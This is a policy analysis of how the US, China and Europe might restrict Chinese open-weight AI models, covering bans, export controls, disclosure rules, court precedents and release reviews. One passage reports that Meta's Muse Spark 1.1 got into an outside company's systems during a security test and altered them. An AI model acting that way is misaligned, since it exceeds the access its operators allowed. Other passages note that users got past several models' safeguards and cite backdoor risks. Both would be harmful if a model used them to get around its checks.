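| Duties on cloud hosts and download sites | Emergency powers or a new law | Rented models and downloads from American sites | Liability for breaches, orders to remove files | White House (2025); CNAS, as voluntary practices |
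| Disclosure of provenance | Partly consumer protection law, otherwise a new law | Companies that build, sell or use AI products | Penalties for false statements | House committees; Trump administration (November 2026) |
| Official warnings | No new authority needed | Nobody has to comply | Public pressure | NSA and the White House cyber office (2025); CNAS |

### A ban under emergency powers

In 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13873 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict dealings in foreign property during a declared emergency. The order allows the Commerce Department to block risky transactions in information technology from foreign adversaries, including China. It covers using the technology as well as buying it, so it could in principle apply to a company that runs a free Chinese model on its own servers.

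Commerce used this power in June 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States and, from that September, from updating existing copies. Customers could still legally use the software. A similar order against Alibaba would hardly affect Airbnb, which buys nothing from Alibaba. To make Airbnb stop using Alibaba's Qwen models, Commerce would have to ban their use, a bigger step than it took against Kaspersky.

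Deliberate violations of IEEPA carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggests that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible. A ban would be nearly impossible to enforce against a hobbyist with a copy on a laptop, but much easier to enforce against a large company, where dozens of engineers would know about the model and any of them might report it.

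The legal basis for a ban is uncertain. IEEPA covers property in which a foreigner has an interest, and Alibaba claims rights in Qwen through its licence. But courts have not settled whether anyone can own copyright in weights, which a computer produces during training. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog examined whether the same 2019 order could have justified limits on access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, and found the argument weak. A ban on Qwen would fit the order better, since it concerns foreign technology that Americans use.

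Congress could avoid these doubts with a new law. Hawley's bill of January 2025 would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China. A workable law would have to answer two questions raised by JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer who wrote against such bans for the Atlantic Council in 2026: how to treat a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, and how to treat a derivative that someone later hosts in Europe.

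### What Entity listing did to Z.ai

The Biden administration added Z.ai to the Entity List in January 2025, according to *US considers more Chinese companies for ‘entity list’*. Since then, Americans have needed a licence, which officials usually refuse, to send the company goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. But anyone can still download Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model.

This is because listing restricts what people send to Z.ai, not what they get from it. When an American engineer downloads GLM-5.3, Hugging Face's servers send her the files. She pays Z.ai nothing and sends it no technology.

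| Action | Does the listing restrict it? |
|---|---|
| Sell Z.ai a server with American chips | Yes, unless the seller has a licence |
| Download GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face | No |
| Run GLM-5.3 on rented American servers | No |
| Paste an employer's unpublished code into Z.ai's own API | Possibly, because the code goes to Z.ai |
| Publish an improvement to GLM-5.3 for everyone | Usually not, because published software is largely exempt |

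A year and a half after the listing, Hugging Face, an American company, openly used GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to investigate the July 2026 break-in. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days.

Axios therefore overstates the case when it writes that listing Chinese laboratories would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Listing might still deter some companies from using the models, and it can make a developer's work harder by denying it chips. A Lawfare article argues that this pressure can backfire, because a company short of resources has more reason to follow the Chinese government's priorities. Z.ai published a leading open model while listed, though it is unclear how much faster it would have moved with free access to American chips.

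Financial sanctions would reach further than the Entity List. Bessent said in July 2026 that both were "on the table". Sanctions forbid almost all dealings with a company, so an American cloud provider could no longer sign the hosting agreement that Moonshot's K3 licence requires. It is less clear whether sanctions would stop free downloads. When the Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash in 2022, it said Americans could still copy and share its open-source code. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the parts of Tornado Cash that nobody could own or change were not property. Alibaba and Moonshot claim ownership of their models and set terms for using them, so a court might treat weights differently.

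### Why no AI ban followed in 2026

In 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have applied its supply-chain powers to Chinese open models. Axios reports that officials who feared regulation would stifle innovation stopped these rules and three other efforts. By July 2026 some of those officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left, and Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 had given supporters of a ban a new argument.

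Trade concerns had meanwhile blocked new additions to the Entity List. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported on 16 June that in 2025 a government committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the list, but that Commerce had not published the decisions. According to its sources, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 because he feared raising tensions with Beijing. China dominates the supply of rare earth minerals, which American car, chip and weapons makers need. As of mid-June, Commerce had not added anyone to the list since October, its longest pause in more than a decade.

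The dispute became public in July. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' anonymous sources said these laboratories or their allies came to the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. A few days later, Bessent threatened sanctions and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distillation. Uren concluded that the internal debate was over and that new listings seemed certain. On 29 July Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models. Cotton (2026) calls the gaps in American open AI "alarming".

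The White House's AI framework, outlined days later, did not settle the question. It invites developers to submit closed models for government review before release. It states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that limits on Chinese models were a separate fight over access and procurement. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

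Trade, fear of a duopoly and the shortage of good American substitutes all help explain the lack of a ban. The trade explanation has the best evidence, but only for Entity listings, and most of it comes from unnamed officials. The administration has since acted more narrowly. It published the order against DeepSeek in federal systems, which the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) announced on 19 October, and a month later it was considering a disclosure rule for private companies. These steps fit the approach one source described to Axios in July, which was "slower and more durable" than a ban and combined procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure.

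### Contractors and critical infrastructure

The House committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that agencies could grant waivers from the federal ban in narrow circumstances.

The number of companies affected by the contract rule depends on what counts as contract work. A narrow rule would cover only models used to do work for the government, such as one a consultancy uses to write a report for an agency. Congress chose a broader rule for Huawei and ZTE in 2018, when it barred agencies from contracting with companies that use the two firms' equipment as an important part of any system, even for private business. If Congress copied that rule, a furniture maker that sells desks to the government would have to stop running its customer service on Qwen or give up its federal contracts.

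Enforcement would be fairly strong in either case. Contractors would certify that they comply, and those who lie to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's losses. Employees who report such fraud can receive a share of what the government recovers, which gives engineers a reason to reveal that their company is secretly using a Chinese model.

Restricting Chinese models in infrastructure is harder because no single regulator covers it. Power companies already follow compulsory supply-chain security standards, but the rules differ for hospitals, water systems and farms. A sensible rule would also depend on what the model is used for, since a model that can shut down part of a power grid is more dangerous than one that summarises the power company's meetings.

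### Cloud hosts and download sites

In 2025 the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. For customers who rent models from cloud providers, this might have had nearly the same effect as a ban. Nobody can guarantee that a model has no backdoor, so a cautious provider would probably have dropped the Chinese models.

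Hosts are practical to regulate because they are few and many customers depend on them, especially for models as large as Kimi K3. A rule restricting American hosts would push most of those customers towards other models or foreign hosts. Airbnb also runs its Qwen models on American providers' servers, and a broad definition of hosting could include that arrangement.

Regulating download sites would be easier than stopping every download. The government might be able to order Hugging Face to remove Qwen, but Alibaba runs its own download site, ModelScope, and any user can pass on a copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once a developer has published weights, controls work only at the right chokepoints. Cloud providers look like a better chokepoint than websites for private business use, because running a large model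 takes expensive hardware and copying its file does not.

CNAS proposes a much milder version of this idea, in which the Commerce Department would write best practices for cloud companies that deploy models from developers they don't trust. Cloud companies have the staff to test a model before offering it to thousands of customers, most of whom lack the staff to test it themselves. But the practices would be voluntary, so a company could ignore them.

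### Labels and warnings

A disclosure rule would let companies use Chinese models but require them to say so. The House committees propose a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials, which is modelled on the component lists that software companies already produce. The bill of materials for Cursor's Composer 2 would name Kimi K2.5 as its base. To be of much use to a security team, it would also need to give the exact version, the main sources of training data and any other models whose answers the developer trained on.

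Under existing law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, for instance by falsely claiming to have built a model from scratch. It would have a weaker case against a company that did not disclose the base model, unless the omission would mislead a reasonable customer about something that mattered.

The government can issue official warnings without new powers. The NSA and the White House cyber office considered one in 2025 to discourage companies from using Chinese models, and a bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies and utilities "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues"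 to save money up front. The history of Huawei's equipment supports his view, but a warning might be more effective if it came with test results and a cheap alternative.

### Can investigators recognise a renamed model?

Every measure except warnings and Entity List designations depends on knowing which products contain Chinese models. Anysphere left a reference to Kimi in Composer 2, but a company that wanted to hide a model's origin would be more careful.

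Investigators with access to the weights can usually tell whether one model was derived from another. Training starts from random numbers, so separately trained models have unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned model's weights resemble its parent's more than chance can explain. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compared all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. They also developed a test for cases where someone has disguised the weights or changed the model's design. It recognised a small model that Meta had made by cutting down a larger one, and it worked even after individual layers were retrained from scratch.

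Tracing is less reliable when an investigator can only send questions to a product. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tested whether a suspect model's answers were more similar to a possible parent's than unrelated models' answers were. Across more than 600 models, the method found 80–90% of derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. One false accusation in every 10 to 20 is an acceptable error rate for choosing whom to investigate, but too high for imposing fines. The tested models also had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi's trillion. Commercial products add instructions and filters that can disguise a model's usual answers.

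Neither method detects distillation, since a Llama model trained on DeepSeek's answers still has Llama's weights. The tests also only trace a model's ancestry, so a regulator couldn't use them to judge whether a model is dangerous, or whether Anysphere's later training removed any faults in Composer 2's Chinese base.

A rule would therefore be hard to enforce if officials had to find hidden models by themselves. It would be easier to enforce if companies had to declare their base models and officials could demand the weights when they had doubts, because lying would then be risky.

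### The First Amendment objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that limit speech, and federal courts have treated computer code as speech since the 1990s. Export rules then classed strong encryption software as a munition. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court held that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing his encryption code. *Banning What Beats Us*, by polispandit, calls this the closest precedent for controlling model weights and says the government backed down.

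The precedent is weaker than it sounds, because the court withdrew its ruling to rehear the case and the government relaxed the rules before a final decision. Another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court upheld an order barring a magazine from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the code did rather than what it expressed.

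Weights are less like ordinary speech than source code is. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that people don't read weights or communicate through them, so there is no general right to share them. Opponents of a ban can reply that researchers study and modify weights, and that Americans use models to write and to get information. Alibaba's American users have First Amendment rights even though the company has none in China. Opponents can also cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda mailed from abroad.

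The most relevant recent case is *TikTok v. Garland*. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the American market. *The Exception That Persists* (Wang and Lee, 2026) describes it as the first federal statute that could remove a major social media platform from the country. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. The justices assumed that the law affected speech but applied a moderately strict test, which asks whether a law serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening much more speech than necessary. They accepted the government's aim of keeping data on about 170 million American users from China. They did not rely on its other argument, that China might manipulate what people saw.

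This reasoning would support a ban on DeepSeek's own app, which sends Americans' data to a Chinese company. It gives much less support to a ban on self-hosted weights, which can run without sending any data to China. To justify that ban, the government would have to cite the risks of hijacking, insecure code or dependence, and explain why testing or disclosure would not be enough. Relying mainly on the models' political slant would invite the strictest constitutional test, because the government would be restricting a product for the views it expresses. ByteDance also had the option of selling TikTok to keep it running, and the dispute ended with a joint venture under majority American ownership. A Chinese developer doesn't have that option for copies of a model that are already on other people's computers.

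A ban by executive order would also have to get past the Berman Amendment to IEEPA, which stops presidents from using the act to block imports of information and informational materials. In 2020 federal judges relied on the amendment to halt Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. No court has decided whether model weights count as informational materials. In CNAS's *Why a broad US TikTok ban is unlikely to take effect soon*, John Costello, a former Commerce official, called the amendment "a proxy for the First Amendment" and warned that larger legal questions would remain even if the government found a way around it. Congress could get around the amendment by passing a statute, as it did for TikTok, but the statute would still be subject to the First Amendment.

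Schnapper-Casteras proposes regulating "conduct, not code", by prosecuting fraud and trade-secret theft while leaving published weights alone. The government also has wide freedom to choose what it buys, so limits on the models contractors use for federal work would probably survive a court challenge. Courts tend to accept rules that require companies to disclose plain facts about their products, which also favours mandatory provenance labels. A ban on private self-hosting would have the weakest legal basis of these options, although judges often defer to the government on national security.

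### What CNAS and the House committees recommend

CNAS's *Red Lines* makes six recommendations:

- Commerce should publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release.
- CISA should issue alerts about these systems and set up a centre where companies and officials share warnings about AI threats.
- Commerce should establish the testing practices for cloud providers.
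- The Energy Department should run a classified programme that attacks Chinese systems to find their weaknesses, as part of its Genesis Mission for AI in science.
- The State Department should meet a core group of allies every month to share information and coordinate action.
- Commerce should report on China's AI industry twice a year.

These are meant to give buyers and officials better information, and none would stop a company from using a Chinese model. The 72-hour target is the hardest to meet. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 about three weeks after Z.ai published its weights, though it tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. A quick test can catch a model that is easy to hijack, but a search for backdoors takes longer, so declaring a model safe after a rushed test could mislead buyers.

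*Red Lines* also objects that no Chinese AI developer has faced American sanctions "of any kind" since 2024. Z.ai went on the Entity List in January 2025, so that is true only if the list's export restrictions don't count as sanctions. CNAS lists Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser on AI, as the report's author and says Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supported it.

Like CNAS, the House committees recommend systematic testing, shared threat information and work with allies. They also propose the provenance rules, the limits on contractors and infrastructure, and penalties for companies that extract American models' abilities without permission. The penalties would fall on those developers, and would affect Airbnb only if they also made it illegal to use the resulting models. Neither Smalley nor Bot Mutiny mentions a recommendation for a general ban on private use,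 even though the chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's equipment.

### What would limits cost?

Start-ups say a ban would raise their costs while foreign rivals kept using the cheaper models. In a letter signed on 22 July 2026, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies called such limits a "tax on intelligence". They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies defended open weights in another letter. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models and said they saved money in every industry (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

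The survey doesn't show how many of those founders used Chinese models rather than American open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Many of the signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Schnapper-Casteras, who quotes both letters, is general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

The cost to a heavy user could still be large. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 have equal scores, but at January 2026 prices, a start-up that used 10 billion tokens a month would pay about $12,000 for Kimi K2.5 and $48,000 for GPT-5.2. The difference, more than $430,000 a year, could pay for two or three engineers. A company that could use a cheap American open model instead would lose much less.

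Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares bans to the high US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices. Retaliation is a realistic worry, because the Commerce Department has carefully avoided provoking Beijing over the Entity List.

The committee chairmen reply that limits cost less before a technology has spread. DoorDash's estimate that replacing an embedded model would take six months partly supports them. If many companies build Chinese models into larger systems over the next few years, a later ban would take longer to carry out and cost more. But if Washington waits, American open models may improve, and tests may show which Chinese models are safe enough. An early ban would impose its full cost now, and the danger it is meant to avoid may turn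 out to be small.

That trade-off depends on how a model is used. A chatbot that answers guests' questions is cheap to replace later, so there is little reason to ban it early. Replacing a model that helps control a water system would take long and careful testing, and a failure could hurt people. Limiting new Chinese models in such systems would avoid most of the expensive removals the chairmen fear, while leaving start-ups free to use the models where a mistake would do little harm.

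## Can the release of model weights be restricted?

A government can stop developers under its authority from publishing weights, but it has little power over the copies once they are published. The United States could block a release by Meta or OpenAI, but only China could block one by Z.ai or Moonshot. So far the United States has not restricted open releases, and China has drafted controls that would allow most of them. Developers can also withhold weights themselves, as Z.ai did for two weeks in August 2026.

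Restricting release goes further than banning use. If Beijing stopped Alibaba from publishing the next Qwen, neither Airbnb nor a criminal could download it.

### Why American export law leaves published material alone

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover software and technical information as well as goods, but they exempt software that is already widely available to the public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces this exemption to the First Amendment value of free access to information. The exemption is also practical, because anyone abroad can download a published file, and requiring a licence to send it would burden exporters who follow the rules without keeping the file from anyone.

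The exemption clearly helps developers whose weights are already online, but it is less certain to protect those about to publish, because the Commerce Department can narrow it. Since 2020, for example, the department has kept export controls on files that let a 3D printer make gun parts, even when someone posts them online.

A similar exception for weights would face a constitutional challenge. A rule that makes people get permission before they publish is a prior restraint, which American courts treat with particular suspicion. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but still classes a restriction on open release as a prior restraint. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights are speech. These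 might include short deadlines for officials and a quick appeal to a judge.

### The January 2025 rule on weights

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The rule applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted open-weight models. Developers could not export the controlled weights to the most restricted group of countries. Elsewhere, only companies based in the most trusted countries could store them, in highly secure data centres, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

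Open models also affected which closed ones needed a licence. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that the rule exempted any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open-weight model. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence, even though it exceeded the general threshold. This made sense, because there is little point in restricting a model if anyone can download one that is just as good. But it also meant that each strong release by DeepSeek could have exempted more American models.

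If a company improved an open model in private, the improved version could fall under the rule if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. Anysphere did about three quarters of the computing for Composer 2 itself, starting from the Kimi base model, so a much larger model made the same way could have counted as a new closed model.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The Harvard essay treats it as rescinded, while Tech Policy Press describes the control on weights as "currently not enforced", so on either account the control restricts nobody at present. That August, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

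### The directive of 12 June 2026

Ten months later the administration used export controls on two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny access to all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Officials feared that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for hacking. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

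The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It has often sent such letters to block chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Export law is hard to apply because the model weights stayed on Anthropic's servers while foreign customers typed questions and received answers. The law treats "releasing" technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access alone doesn't count as a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

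Commerce could reply that a customer might distil the model from its answers. The Harvard essay disputes this argument because the rules on releases to foreigners exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it, much as a distiller reconstructs a model's skills. Rozenshtein offers Commerce a narrower argument, that particular answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon, but that would be a poor basis for cutting off every answer to every foreigner. In January 2026 the House had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

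An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned that the precedent could affect far more than one or two developers. By 1 July Commerce had reversed its decision on Fable 5.

Export law fits model weights much better than it fits access to a model. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" because whoever has the file has the technology. An American developer that planned to publish a very capable model might therefore receive a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, and would have to argue that the exemption for published material protected it. But the June order took effect within hours only because Anthropic still held the weights. If Anthropic had already published them, foreigners would have kept their copies even if the company had fully complied.

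### Where controls can still work

Khawam's advice is to apply export controls at chokepoints, and there are at least four that a government might try:

| Point of control | What a government could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for training | Slow the development of future models | No effect on models that already exist |
| The developer, before publication | Delay or prevent the release | Works only on developers under that government's authority |
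| Download sites | Make the file harder to find | Anyone with a copy can share it |
| Cloud hosts | Deny large models to people without their own hardware | Small models run almost anywhere, and some hosts are abroad |

The developer is by far the best place to apply restrictions, because one decision by the developer affects every later user. Once the weights are published, cloud hosts are the best remaining place, but mainly for models as large as Kimi K3. Controls on cloud hosts might miss cheaper models, such as the DeepSeek model that CrowdStrike linked to the South Korean bank breaches.

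Chip controls act at an earlier stage than restrictions on releasing weights, and they take longer to have an effect. Just Security's essay on technological power acknowledges that export controls can gain time, but questions whether they can determine who leads in AI when improvements spread through open releases around the world.

It is unclear whether the frontier AI bills before Congress in early December 2026 would cover open or foreign weights. A bill that regulated only developers would bind Meta and OpenAI, but American officials would struggle to enforce it against Z.ai. A bill that regulated anyone who offered a model in the United States would also apply to the cloud companies that host GLM-5.3. Neither kind of bill would stop people from downloading weights from a site in another country.

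### China's draft export controls

Beijing, unlike Washington, has authority over Chinese developers. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), excludes technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The draft would therefore not restrict the published weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

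Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for Xinhua, relay the commerce ministry's explanation of how the controls would apply to restricted AI technology:

| How the technology goes abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| New open-source release | Automatic licence, granted more or less on filing |
| Installation on servers abroad | Covered by the controls |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Covered, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
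| API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls |

The Chinese draft does nearly the reverse of what Commerce did to Anthropic. The American order treated remote access as an export, while the draft leaves remote access unrestricted and regulates the transfer of the technology itself. China's approach suits its developers, which keep their weights and earn money from an API. It would suit foreign customers less if it led companies to stop publishing weights and offer only an API.

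The draft is hardest to apply to hacking. One entry would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, and another would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, and the model also builds working exploits. A successor might qualify for an automatic licence under the first entry or be barred under the second. Much depends on the details of the entries, most of which have specific technical thresholds, according to the ministry's comments in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data.

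The public had until 15 November to comment, but a registration requirement took effect on 16 October. Companies must now register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there, giving the recipient, country, purpose and expected value. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

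The two registrations suggest that Beijing doesn't currently intend to stop open releases. But registration gives officials advance notice of what companies plan to publish, and the ministry could later replace automatic licences with case-by-case decisions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The research firm Trivium China said the government was trying to balance its models' competitiveness against security risks. The October draft, with its easy licences for open source, was much milder than the July talks had suggested.

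### Z.ai's two-week delay

In August, before the draft existed, Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. It said it would use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the weights once they were public.

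The work on safeguards seems to have achieved little, since Anthropic's researchers easily got past them after the release. The partners' early access was probably more useful, because a flaw fixed before the release stays fixed. But two weeks is a short time to find a flaw, write and test a fix, and persuade customers to install it.

Moonshot left a similar gap of 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights, and British and American government testers examined the model during that time. A longer delay would help defenders more but also hurt the developer more. If a company waited three months while its rivals published, nobody might want its model any longer. Developers would have less reason to fear a long delay if a rule applied to all of them.

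### Should open models face the same review as closed ones?

The White House's voluntary review covers closed models before release, but apparently not open ones. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it should cover both. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got into an outside company's systems during a security test and altered them. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should excuse Meta from testing 1.2 as rigorously as 1.1. If anything, the case for testing is stronger, since Meta cannot recall published weights.

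Critics reply that a review would be pointless because users can remove any safeguards it approves. MacCarthy himself describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered, though its answer may not have been correct. MacCarthy responds that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation. That is true but not very persuasive, because a closed developer can watch for customers who try this and block them.

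A better response is for reviewers to remove an open model's safeguards and measure what it can do without them. For a closed model, they would measure what a determined customer could get it to do despite the developer's filters. Both would face the same limit on danger, but because the tests differ, an open model might fail where an otherwise identical closed one passed.

Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, written soon after DeepSeek released R1, proposes a similar model-by-model approach. Reviewers would ask how much a release added to what people could already get. Developers would share the riskiest models, such as those that could help design biological weapons, only with vetted researchers, and could publish the rest. But each release adds to what people can already get, so the least cautious developer would in effect set the standard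 for everyone else. For example, now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, an American model that is equally good at hacking adds little danger and should pass.

MacCarthy would ban models that failed the review and enforce the ban through Hugging Face and cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun bans disarm only the law-abiding, and points out that such bans have made people safer. A ban would make a model harder to find and deter ordinary companies from using it, but copying a file costs almost nothing, unlike making and smuggling a gun.

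Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), however, warn in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that restrictions on American models push foreign customers towards Chinese ones. They note that within days of the June directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, promising borderless access, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as free from "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser insist that none of this was coincidence. The releases are weak evidence, because Z.ai must have begun training GLM-5.2 long before the directive. The advertising is better evidence, because companies chose to market their models by appealing to the fear that Washington might cut off American ones.

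Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument is about closed models, but it also applies to open ones. If Meta needed a licence to publish weights and Alibaba got one automatically, developers abroad would have another reason to build on Qwen. However, they don't oppose regulation at home. They point out that China requires public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, and that more than 700 models had completed it by the end of 2025 without halting the industry. This is good evidence that a fast-growing industry can keep growing under reviews. It is weaker evidence of how long a serious test of hacking ability would take, since the Chinese assessments also screen for political content.

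Restrictions might also lead companies that now run Chinese models openly to keep using them in secret, which would make it harder for officials to warn them about newly discovered flaws. MacCarthy expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground and counts that as a success, because few ordinary businesses would then use them. He is probably right if the review blocks only an occasional model and good substitutes remain. If it blocked most of the leading Chinese models, many more companies would be tempted to hide their use.

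### What a US-China understanding would need

An American review could delay the release of American weights, but a Chinese developer could still publish a similar model. MacCarthy therefore wants Washington to seek Beijing's cooperation. The two governments have already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. Both also fear AI's hacking ability. Beijing worries about models such as Anthropic's Mythos, and its commerce ministry cited the danger of AI that writes malicious software by itself as one reason for the October draft.

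An understanding on release would have to define which abilities trigger a delay. Building complete exploits without human help is one candidate, because testers can measure it. Both countries would also need to trust the results. Neither would want to hand over unreleased weights, but each could let the other's testers query its models, or both could run the same test and exchange scores. Testers would have to use versions without safeguards, which developers may be reluctant to share with a rival government.

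Breaches of a restriction on releasing weights would be unusually easy to detect because the releases are public. They would also be impossible to undo, so each government would have to stop its developers beforehand instead of relying on punishment. China's registration system could help with this, but the United States has no equivalent for open models.

The bargain itself would be harder to reach. A limit on open release would hurt Chinese companies more, because China's best models are often open while America's best are closed. MacCarthy suggests requiring open and closed models from any country to pass a safety review before they can enter the American market. That would give Washington some leverage over Moonshot, which wants paid agreements with the companies that host K3, but less over a developer that earns nothing from American downloads. Beijing might ask for relief from chip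 controls or the Entity List in return, and Washington would have to accept limits on American open models that it has so far refused to impose.

MacCarthy is encouraged by the two countries' joint work against child pornography networks and online scam centres. Neither government benefits from those crimes, but each would like an AI that can find flaws in the other's systems. An agreement that restricted only publication would avoid part of that problem, because both governments could still use such models while keeping them from criminals. It wouldn't bind developers in other countries, who might publish an equally capable model later. Even so, open models are only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so a delay of a few months could nearly double the time defenders have to prepare.

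## How have European governments responded?

European governments have mostly acted against DeepSeek's app and have not restricted downloadable weights. The European Union (EU) also regulates models themselves through its AI Act, whatever country they come from, but most Chinese developers don't appear to follow its rules. European companies have a reason to use Chinese weights that American companies lack, because Washington showed in June 2026 that it could cut off European companies' access to American models overnight.

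### The measures against DeepSeek

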